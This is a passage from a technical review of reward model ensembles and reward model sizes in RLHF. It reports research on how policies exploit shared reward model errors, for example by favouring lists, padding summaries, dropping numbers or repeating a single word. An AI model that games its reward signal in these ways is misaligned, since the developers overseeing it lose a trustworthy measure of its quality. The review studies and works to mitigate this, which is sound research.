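The full formula never scores a response below the lowest score in the ensemble, but the variance penalty can. At τ = 1 it already gives the exploiting response 0.38, although no reward model scored it below 0.5. That does no harm here, but the penalty would also push a good response below its lowest score if one member scored it unusually highly.

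Hahami and colleagues suggest setting τ equal to the policy's KL penalty coefficient, which would leave no extra setting to tune. A KL coefficient of 0.01 would then give λ = 50, while the experiments above used values such as 0.1 and 0.5. With λ = 50, even the slight disagreement over the ordinary response would lower its score by a full point. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients need not be equal, and suggest that choosing λ separately may compensate for variances that don't accurately reflect the reward models' uncertainty.

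Small ensembles also estimate that uncertainty poorly. With five members and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. Higher-order terms of the expansion are even harder to estimate, so Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as the default despite its flaws.

### Several small reward models or one large one?

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ensembles still helped when the reward models were larger or trained on more data. The minimum and the variance penalty helped even when each reward model was nearly as large as the policy. The researchers conclude that developers can combine ensembles with larger reward models. They also point out that a larger reward model requires a larger pretrained model, while an ensemble only requires fine-tuning an existing one several times.

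This doesn't show whether a developer with a fixed budget should choose an ensemble or a single larger model. Five reward models of 1 billion parameters take about as much memory and computation to run as one of 5 billion. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) object to ensembles because keeping several reward models in memory limits how large each can be.

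*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* comes closest to testing an ensemble against a single reward model of the same total size. It compares one reward model the size of the policy with three smaller ones, whose scores are combined by subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from their mean. The researchers trained the policies with a variant of GRPO and measured how often a gold judge preferred the final policy's answers to reference answers.

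| Task | Policy and single reward model | Ensemble | Win rate before training | After training, single reward model | After training, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Pythia 1B | 3 × 410M | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summarization | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3 × 0.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summarization | Pythia 2.8B | 3 × 1B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summarization | Qwen2.5 3B | 3 × 1.5B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
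| General instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3 × 0.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 3 × 1.5B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

The single reward model did better in all four summarization settings, even though the ensemble had 50% more parameters in the 3-billion-parameter case. On general instructions, training against the single reward model made the policy worse, while training against the ensemble left it about as good as before.

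The comparison also partly accounts for computation, because a training step took almost exactly as long with three small reward models as with one large one (7.5 seconds in the smallest setting). But four of the six ensemble results come from a single run, and the table shows only the end of training, when a policy may be long past its peak. With the single 1-billion-parameter reward model, for example, the win rate reached 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%.

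The small size of the ensemble's members doesn't explain its worst result. When the researchers replaced the three 410-million-parameter reward models with three of 1 billion parameters, the final win rate was 5.9%, so the ensemble did worse than a single reward model despite having three times as many parameters in total. One of the policy's summaries consisted largely of the word "help", which could earn a high reward only if all three members overrated it. No published study seems to compare an ensemble with one larger reward model of equal total size over complete gold reward curves.

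### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) measured the time both steps took with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters. One model took about an hour to train and 382 milliseconds to score a batch of responses. An ensemble of four took about four hours to train and 1,544 milliseconds to score a batch.

An ensemble needs far fewer parameters if its reward models share everything except the output layer. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave a single 1.3-billion-parameter reward model three output layers and used the lowest of their three scores. Each extra output layer adds only a few thousand parameters. With a policy of the same size and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model, the shared version reached about the same gold reward as three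 separate reward models, and both avoided the fall in gold reward that occurred under ordinary PPO. The shared version needed one pass through the preference data, while the separate models needed three passes to prevent overoptimization.

Surprisingly, three output layers on the same network disagree enough to be useful. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work on summarization in which disagreement between such layers was only weakly related to the model's errors. They suggest that the results differ because their own dataset has more open-ended questions, but they did not test this.

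Low-rank adapters (LoRA) allow more variation between members. They leave the pretrained weights fixed and add a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. A rank-8 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 66,000 parameters, compared with 17 million in the full matrix. Fu and Xue cite a comparison in which adapter ensembles resisted overoptimization better than ensembles of output layers. Adapters save much more memory than computation because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, every adapter still has to score every response during policy training.

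Zhang and colleagues avoid the ensemble altogether by estimating uncertainty from a single reward model. Let e be the vector of numbers that the reward model's output layer converts into a score. Their estimate is

$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_j e_j e_j^\top$$

where the sum runs over all the responses in the preference data, b is a constant, and λ here is a small number that keeps M invertible. U is low for a response that resembles many training examples and high for one that resembles few. The policy then trains against the most pessimistic output layer that is still consistent with the data. This adds little computation to scoring, so a developer can spend the whole budget on one large reward model. In the six settings in the table above, it gave a higher final win rate than the ensemble in four.

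### Averaging weights instead of scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) train several reward models and average their parameters to make one model, which takes no more compute to run than any single member. Averaging the weights of unrelated neural networks normally produces a useless model. It works here because all the members derive from the same pretrained model and their weights stay close enough together that models interpolated between them are also accurate. The members differ in learning rate, data order and the checkpoint of the initial fine-tuning they start from.

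Averaging the weights of many reward models is similar to averaging their scores, but it suppresses quirks of individual training runs more strongly. Suppose a reward model can use a feature only if its earlier layers detect the feature and its output layer gives it weight, and that a training run learns to do both with probability p. Averaging the models' scores gives the feature influence p. Averaging their weights shrinks both the detector and the output weight to p times their usual strength, so the feature's influence is p². A feature that 90% of runs learn then outweighs one that 20% of runs learn by about 20 to 1, compared with 4.5 to 1 for averaged scores. A flaw that every run learns keeps its full influence when weights are averaged.

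This prediction held up when Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the score-averaged one, and it was more accurate on summaries from new models.

In reinforcement learning on the summarization task, a policy trained against a weight-averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model. Averaging more reward models delayed the fall in quality, but quality peaked no higher with ten models than with six. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because the four extra models were less accurate. Weight averaging also beat score averaging, but they tested score averaging with only two models and did not try taking the minimum score or penalizing variance in the scores. The comparison therefore leaves out the strongest kinds of ensemble.

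UMM-RM applies a similar idea inside one network. Fu and Xue made eight copies of some of its layers, called "experts". One expert processes every token, and a small router chooses which of the other seven to use. After training the network on preference data, they merged the eight copies into one by a weighted average. The merged model took about two hours to train and ran as fast as an ordinary reward model.

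When six of the seven optional experts were active for each token during training, the resulting policy beat one trained on the mean of four reward models in 22.0% of comparisons, lost in 17.6% and tied in the rest. It beat a policy trained with the minimum rule in 28.3% of comparisons and lost in 11.5%. With four active experts, it lost to the policy trained on the mean more often than it won. Gold reward still declined after its peak.

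The ordinary reward model was a weak baseline in this experiment, picking the preferred response in only 44.6% of one set of helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than guessing. Of the three ensemble rules, the mean appears to have worked best here, but the minimum and the variance penalty did better in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The best rule may therefore depend on the reward models and the data.

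## Which errors survive an ensemble?

Combining several reward models removes the errors they make independently but not the ones they share. In the most thorough experiment on human preference data, ensembles of five reward models usually beat single ones. But all the models in an ensemble overrated some of the same habits, such as answering in lists, and the policies trained against the ensembles adopted them.

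### The arithmetic of shared error

If the errors of k reward models each have variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ, the error of their average score has variance ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/k. For five reward models, that is 0.84σ² if ρ is 0.8, and 0.36σ² if ρ is 0.2. Averaging k correlated reward models reduces variance as much as averaging k/(1 + (k−1)ρ) independent ones. Five are equivalent to 1.2 independent models at ρ = 0.8 and 2.8 at ρ = 0.2, and the equivalent number can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the ensemble.

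Afrin and Shihab (2026) apply this to best-of-n in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If the error averaged across the reward models has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the ensemble overstates the quality of the response it selects by at most √(2v log n) on average, apart from any constant offset. For best-of-64, the limit is 2.88σ with one reward model. With five, it is 2.64σ at ρ = 0.8 and 1.73σ at ρ = 0.2.

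### Reward models that agree until someone optimizes

How large ρ is depends on what the members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied this directly. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned every model five times as a reward model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks:

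- summarizing Reddit posts, with human comparisons as training data;
- continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, also with human comparisons;
- summarizing news articles without contradicting them, with labels for factual consistency instead of comparisons.

The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on held-out data. For Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Best-of-64 sampling revealed larger differences between them. The table shows how much a reward model's top-ranked summary gains over a random summary, both in that model's score and in the scores of other reward models of the same size. It also shows how often two reward models pick the same summary out of 64, which would happen 1.6% of the time by chance.

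| Size | Gain confirmed, same pretraining | Gain confirmed, different pretraining | Same pick, same pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 94% | 80% | 59% | 30% |
| 770M | 92% | 74% | 55% | 26% |
| 3B | 89% | 76% | 43% | 26% |

Larger reward models did not converge on the same top-rated responses. Checking a 3-billion-parameter reward model against another with the same pretraining would have suggested that 11% of its gain was illusory, compared with 24% when checking it against one with different pretraining. Even 24% may be too low, since all 25 reward models learned from the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the split-data test by Bai and colleagues understated reward hacking because its two reward models shared their pretraining data.

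As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged further, especially under a weak KL penalty and when the models' pretraining differed.

### What different pretraining adds

Eisenstein and colleagues built two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a finetune ensemble all start from the same pretrained model, while each member of a pretrain ensemble starts from its own. The researchers also added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero, so that the members' scores have a common zero point.

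A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data, then judged how often the selected response beat one from the initial policy. These are the win rates when the ensembles average their scores:

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best-of-64 | 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, best-of-64 | 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
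| Reddit summaries, best-of-64 | 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Conversation, best-of-32 | 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Conversation, best-of-32 | 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Conversation, best-of-32 | 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Using reward models with different pretraining roughly doubled the benefit of an ensemble for summaries and added one or two points for conversation. Averaging the models' scores was usually the best way to combine them, or close to it.

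Reinforcement learning moved the policies much farther from their starting point. The next table gives the judge's average score for Reddit summaries under a KL penalty of 0.03 and a weaker penalty of 0.01. A lower score under the weaker penalty means that the extra optimization made the summaries worse.

| Size of each reward model | Single | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
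| 220M | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| 770M | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| 3B | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, even a pretrain ensemble only reduced the decline in performance. At 770 million parameters, it was the only option that kept improving. At 3 billion, no option declined, and the two kinds of ensemble performed equally well by the end.

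An ensemble of smaller reward models can replace a larger one, but perhaps only if its members are already fairly good and were pretrained separately. On summaries, five 220-million-parameter models did far worse than one 770-million-parameter model, whatever their pretraining, even though they have more parameters in total. Five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models, with 3.9 billion parameters in total, matched a single 3-billion-parameter model on summaries under best-of-64 and beat it under reinforcement learning at the weaker penalty. With shared pretraining, they fell short of it in both comparisons. Few developers can use separately pretrained members, because they usually start from one existing base model.

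The T5 judge probably overrates all of these policies, since it was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also prompted a large PaLM 2 model, which was not trained on those comparisons, to judge the results for the 3-billion-parameter reward models. By its ratings, ensembles again beat single models, and pretrain ensembles beat finetune ensembles for summaries under best-of-64. But under reinforcement learning, win rates fell as KL distance grew in more cases than they did with the T5 judge.

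### Exploits that every member rewarded

Reading the policies' outputs revealed problems that did not show in the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues describe five exploits that appeared whether they trained the policy on a single 770-million-parameter reward model or on a pretrain ensemble of five.

In conversation, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest text they shared with the original post. News summaries, which the policy had to keep factually consistent, became very short and dropped their numbers, presumably because a summary without numbers can't contain a wrong one. Ensembles brought little improvement of any kind on that task.

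The exploits seem to have more than one origin. In the Reddit data, people slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied more. Every reward model learned these preferences, and the policies then took both traits far beyond anything in the data. The preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses. The reward models may have picked it up through some related feature or from pretraining.

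None of the usual ways of combining scores helps when every member makes the same error. If all five members add 2 points for a list, the mean and the minimum both rise by 2 and the variance doesn't change. Members' scores tend to differ for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but differ too little for responses far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

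*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how quickly averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking. But as the number of runs grows, the average approaches the score a typical run would give, so any flaw common to the runs remains. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on math problems against several evaluator models had a smoother reward curve than one trained against a single evaluator. It still collapsed late in training, when the ensemble's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell.

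### Why an earlier study was more optimistic

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reported that an ensemble with a small KL penalty eliminated overoptimization, although all the ensemble's members shared one pretrained model. Two design differences probably explain much of the contrast.

The source of the labels matters because in that study a gold reward model both labelled the training data and judged the results. If the gold model scores long answers highly, long answers are good by definition, so it isn't an error when all members learn from the labels to favour length. The errors that do count come from limited data, limited size and randomly flipped labels, and a larger share of these should vary between training runs. Human labels contain consistent biases, which a judge that didn't label the data can expose.

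The other difference is how each study measured quality against KL distance. The earlier study recorded both repeatedly as each policy trained. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each penalty strength, for 20,000 steps, and plotted only the end points. They argue that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have exploited the reward model as fully as it could at that distance. This objection matters only if gold reward depends on more than KL distance. Gao and colleagues found that it didn't, but some later experiments found that it also depends on how the policy reached that distance.

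The two sets of results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. By the T5 judge's scores, pretrain ensembles of the two larger sizes didn't overoptimize either, even at the weakest penalty. Reading the text revealed the shared exploits, and a similar inspection might have found some in the earlier study too, if its gold model gave them high scores.

### Does disagreement reveal error?

Many remedies treat disagreement within an ensemble as a sign of error. If the scores share a zero point, the expected variance of the k scores around their own mean is

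$$\frac{k-1}{k}(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$$

For five members, the disagreement between them is 0.16σ² at ρ = 0.8 and 0.64σ² at ρ = 0.2. This disagreement and the error that survives averaging always add up to σ². So for individual errors of a given size, an ensemble with less disagreement has more error left in its average.

When the members of an ensemble closely agree, they may all be right or all be wrong in the same way. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot distinguish these cases. If five reward models all give a response 3 points, its true quality could be 3, or it could be 1 with every model scoring it 2 points too high. Telling the cases apart requires an outside measure of quality, and a useful one may need a lot of data. For math problems with checkable answers, Afrin and Shihab estimate that bounding an ensemble's error tightly would take about 100,000 pairs of responses.

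High disagreement is more informative. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten identically configured reward models from one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and their scores for the same response varied widely. They then changed PPO so that the KL penalty on each response was proportional to the variance of its ten scores. They trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with each method and evaluated them with a larger reward model. It rated 29% of the policies trained with ordinary PPO below the initial policy, compared with 5% of those trained with the modified version. Average reward did not differ significantly between the two methods.

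Penalizing disagreement among the reward models protected against unlucky runs but did not improve the typical run. The theory behind the method assumes that the models' errors are independent and average zero, which rules out shared bias. The penalty is weakest where the models agree, so it would do the least to restrain an exploit that they all reward.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that disagreement rose together with reward hacking. They prepared a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three levels of caution, then optimized each version against three reward models of 1.7 billion parameters. Average disagreement was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09, while their measure of accumulated hacking was 31, 43 and 146. This evidence is weak because there were only three settings, and hacking more than tripled between the last two while disagreement rose by 3%. The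 underlying gap between proxy and true reward was also negative most of the time and reached about −3 million in one setting, which suggests that dividing by a starting reward close to zero distorted it.

Rules that penalize disagreement should beat a plain average if disagreement reliably marks errors. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for combining five reward models and judges under best-of-32 on grade-school math. None selected correct answers significantly more often than a plain average. The ensemble helped a little, raising the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over single models. The test was small, with 120 problems, and the policy got only 3% of its answers right.

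*RewardUQ* (2026) tests the uncertainty estimates themselves. It compares two kinds of ensemble with two single-model methods, including one that, like the method of Zhang and colleagues, measures how unfamiliar a response is. The scoring rewards confident correct rankings and penalizes confident wrong ones. No method was best everywhere. The reward model's size and starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The gains from size diminished, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in larger models. It did not test whether better estimates lead to better policies.

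### When reward models share a base model

Developers usually build reward models from a few families of base models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) treats Llama 3 as the default, with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 as good alternatives. The choice of base model clearly affects the reward model. Malik and colleagues found that, on math, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat their own 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama.

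Pretraining influences a reward model's values as well as its skills. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama ranked words about achievement and freedom relatively higher, while those built on Gemma favored words about love and relationships. The base models showed the same difference before any reward training.

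Christian and colleagues then trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data with identical settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Training on roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two. An ensemble of five Gemma reward models would therefore probably share Gemma's biases, even if each was trained with a different seed.

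Mixing model families should help, but studies of language models as judges suggest a limit. These judges are prompted rather than trained on comparisons, so they are only a rough guide to reward models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. A larger panel with the same average correlation could never be equivalent to more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

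Better judges may share even more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or architecture, or if both are accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. For ten weaker judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, the correlation was 0.21.

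Wrong reference labels could explain part of the difference, because a mislabelled pair counts as an error for every judge that gets it right. The three strong judges had a measured accuracy of about 92%. If 4% of the labels were wrong, judges with that measured accuracy would show a correlation of about 0.43 between their measured errors, even if their actual mistakes were independent.

Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of strong judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of weaker open models. Adding five open judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The formula at the start of this section assumes equally accurate members, and a weak member can add more error than its independence removes.

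Diversity may have another drawback in RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that PPO can work much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different lineages, and an ensemble that spans several families always contains members unrelated to the policy.

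## What sizes have developers chosen for reward models and policies?

Developers have reported reward models ranging from 29 times smaller than the policy to thousands of times larger, although the most extreme ratios come from Anthropic's research runs with very small policies. Several well-documented pairs are equal in size. Developers mostly give practical reasons for their choices, such as compute, memory and stable training. In controlled comparisons, reward models five to ten times the policy's size improved results, most clearly in mathematics.

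### Published sizes

Most of the figures in the table come from the developers' own reports. OpenAI described InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Anthropic's assistant is the one Bai and colleagues trained. DeepMind presented its chatbot Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), and Google presented its family of small open models in *Gemma 2* (2024). The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the source for the newest entry. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the table gives both total and active parameters.

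| Year | Model | Policy | Reward model | Size ratio | Reward model built from | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | 6B | 4.6:1, 1:1, 1:29 | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | Saves compute; training at 175B could be unstable |
| 2022 | Anthropic's assistant | 13M to 52B | 52B, or the policy's size | 4,000:1 to 1:1 | Pretrained language model | To study the effect of scale |
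| 2022 | Sparrow | 70B | Two of 70B | 1:1 | Chinchilla 70B | Shared layers save memory |
| 2024 | Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | Not stated | About 10:1 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1T total, 32B active | The policy itself | 1:1 | The policy after fine-tuning | Judge keeps pace with the policy |

Nvidia's Nemotron-4 policy and reward model are also the same size. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 340 billion parameters, and the reward model from the same family that Frick and colleagues tested has 340 billion too.

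These choices are weak evidence about robustness. A developer may have used a small reward model because they accepted more overoptimization in return for a cheaper run, or a large one because it was already available. The sample is also skewed, because closed laboratories now publish very little about the reward models behind their best systems.

The Gemma 2 report describes the reward model only as "an order of magnitude larger than the policy". Applied to each policy separately, that would mean reward models of roughly 26, 90 and 270 billion parameters. A single reward model can't be ten times the size of each of the three policies, because the largest policy is about ten times the size of the smallest. Google may have used several reward models, or the phrase may be imprecise.

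### Why OpenAI stayed at 6 billion parameters

OpenAI trained reward models of up to 175 billion parameters for InstructGPT, and according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the larger ones had lower validation loss. OpenAI nevertheless used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy, partly because PPO's value network started as a copy of the reward model. The value network predicts how much reward the policy will earn, and PPO compares each response's actual reward with that prediction. An unstable 175-billion-parameter reward model would therefore have been a poor starting point for the value network too.

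A larger reward model also had little room to score higher on the usual accuracy measure. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and the reward models predicted their training labellers' choices about 72% of the time. But as the previous sections explain, this accuracy is a poor guide to what happens under heavy optimization.

InstructGPT's training was useful despite the small reward model. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had examples of the task in its prompt. Some of that gain came from fine-tuning on human demonstrations, before the reward model was used. A reward model 29 times smaller than its policy can therefore be usable, though these results don't rule out that the size gap did some harm.

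### What a larger reward model costs

A model with N parameters needs roughly 2N arithmetic operations to process one token and 6N to learn from it. For a policy of size P, a reward model of size R and a value network of size V, one PPO update costs about

$$C \approx 10P + 2R + 8V$$

operations for each token of a response. The policy's share consists of writing the token (2P), computing its probability under the initial policy for the KL penalty (2P) and updating the weights (6P). The reward model only scores the response (2R), while the value network makes a prediction and then learns from the result (8V). The estimate ignores the prompt and assumes one update per response.

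| Setup | P | R | V | Billions of operations per token | Share due to R and V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest InstructGPT policy | 1.3B | 6B | 6B | 73 | 82% |
| Largest InstructGPT policy | 175B | 6B | 6B | 1,810 | 3% |
| The same policy with a 175B reward model | 175B | 175B | 175B | 3,500 | 50% |
| 9B policy, equal reward model, no value network | 9B | 9B | – | 108 | 17% |
| 9B policy, reward model ten times larger, no value network | 9B | 90B | – | 270 | 67% |

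Training the largest InstructGPT policy with a 175-billion-parameter reward model would have taken almost twice as much arithmetic as it did. Most of the extra arithmetic comes from the value network, which has to be trained as well as run. Algorithms without a value network, such as GRPO and RLOO, greatly reduce the extra arithmetic for large reward models. But even with these algorithms, training with a reward model ten times larger than the policy takes 2.5 times as much arithmetic as training with one of equal size.

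The reward model's share of the running time is usually smaller than these figures suggest. The policy generates a response one token at a time, while a reward model with a numerical output can process the whole response at once, which uses the hardware far more efficiently.

Memory can be the tighter limit. A frozen reward model typically takes 2 bytes per parameter, or 140 gigabytes at 70 billion parameters. A network being trained with the common Adam optimizer takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the optimizer stores several extra numbers for each weight. At that rate, a 6-billion-parameter value network needs 96 gigabytes, and a 175-billion-parameter one needs 2.8 terabytes.

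Most systems need computing resources for reward models only during training, because users interact only with the policy. Sparrow also needed them for every answer, because it wrote eight responses to each message, scored them all with both reward models and showed the user the best one.

### Building the reward model from the policy

DeepMind saved memory by having Sparrow's policy and two reward models share most of their layers. All three came from Chinchilla, a language model with 80 layers. One reward model predicted which response people would prefer, and the other estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a rule. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* reports that fine-tuning changed only the last 16 layers, so all three networks could use one copy of the other 64. If the parameters are spread evenly over the layers, the three networks need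 about 98 billion parameters in memory instead of 210 billion.

DeepMind also saved memory by including the text of a rule in the rule model's input, so that it could train one network on all the rules instead of one per rule.

Another reason to start from the policy's weights is to ensure that both models encode the same facts. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, started Meta's reward models from checkpoints of the chat model for this reason. If the policy encodes facts that the reward model lacks, the reward model can't tell a correct statement from a plausible invention, and training may favour inventions. A reward model made from the policy's checkpoint also has the same size by default, so many 1:1 ratios may be a by-product of convenience. Malik and colleagues found that PPO can perform worse when the reward model and policy come from different lineages, which gives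 developers a further reason to start from the policy's weights.

A reward model that shares the policy's pretraining, or even its layers, may also share its blind spots. Nobody seems to have measured whether this drawback outweighs the benefit of a common starting point.

### One large model for several policies

Developers usually release models in several sizes, and they can reduce the work per policy by training and checking one large reward model for the whole family. OpenAI did this with its 6-billion-parameter reward model, and Anthropic did it with its 52-billion-parameter one in some of its experiments. The reward model must still score each policy's outputs.

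Touvron and colleagues at Meta applied rejection sampling, which is best-of-n followed by fine-tuning on the selected responses, only to their 70-billion-parameter chat model. They then fine-tuned the smaller chat models on the large model's selected responses, without running a reward model during that training. The smaller models therefore could not learn to exploit the reward model's errors through their own sampling, though they could copy any errors already present in the selected responses.

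Meta used a similar method for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the reward model was typically used to choose among 10 to 30 responses per prompt, usually generated by the best policy from the previous round. By the best-of-n formula, that is 1.4 to 2.4 nats of selection per round. Touvron and colleagues also trained better reward models as new batches of preference data arrived. With little selection per round and repeated updates, the reward model is under less optimization pressure than in one long reinforcement learning run, so it may not need to be as large. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons, by contrast, came from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

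*Gemma* (2024) describes a reward model trained on human comparisons and a separate "high capacity model" that compared the trained policies with baselines. Google used those comparisons to choose training settings and limit reward hacking. This large model worked rather like a gold reward model, and the policy never trained on its scores. For *Gemma 2*, Google kept a similar algorithm but switched to a reward model that was about ten times larger than the policy and placed more emphasis on multi-turn conversations.

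Google gave no reason for the change, but a developer of small models is well placed to make it. Google already had a larger model, which wrote most of the responses for Gemma 2's supervised fine-tuning. A reward model ten times the size of a 9-billion-parameter policy is still an ordinary model to run, whereas one ten times the size of a trillion-parameter policy would be enormous.

### Do larger reward models pay off?

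*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, has the most complete comparison of reward model sizes in an open training recipe. They trained a 13-billion-parameter policy, Tülu 2, with PPO against reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each reward model, one on the UltraFeedback dataset alone and one on a mixture that added five more datasets, including one for math. They averaged the policies' scores across six categories of benchmarks.

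| Reward model | RewardBench | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | – | 46.0 | – | 56.8 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

With UltraFeedback, the smaller reward model produced a gain of 5.4 points, compared with 6.0 for the larger one. Most of the difference comes from grade-school math (GSM8K). The formula above implies that the larger reward model increases training compute by about 44% if the value network stays at 13 billion parameters. The researchers recommend the larger reward model for the best results, but note that the smaller one does almost as well when compute is limited.

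Changing the reward model's training data could cancel the benefit of size. When trained on the mixture instead of UltraFeedback alone, the 70-billion-parameter reward model produced a policy that scored 6.5 points lower on GSM8K. This reward model also scored lower on RewardBench than the 13-billion-parameter one trained on the mixture, mainly on reasoning, which RewardBench tests mostly with code. The researchers suspect that noisy comparisons from StackExchange lowered its score, because a larger model has more capacity to fit noise. Overall, they rank the quality of preference data as most important, followed by the training algorithm and then the reward model.

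The larger reward models were more useful on prompts chosen for a particular skill. When the policy trained on GSM8K's training questions, both 70-billion-parameter reward models gave significant improvements, and the best policy reached 62%, 16 points above its starting score. The 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model did worse on any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. These results are consistent with larger reward models staying reliable over a wider range of inputs, but they don't test overoptimization because the comparison has no gold reward curves.

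The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, which started at an average score of 61.3. It reached 64.9 with a reward model of its own size and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. When they added math and coding prompts to the training set, the policy trained with the larger reward model fell to 58.9, below its starting point, and its score on reasoning tasks dropped from 60.8 to 40.6. Using a reward model almost nine times the policy's size therefore did not prevent the harm from a poor match between prompts and reward.

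The best reward model size could also depend on which benchmark developers use to decide when to stop training. As training continued, AlpacaEval scores kept improving, while scores on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, fell.

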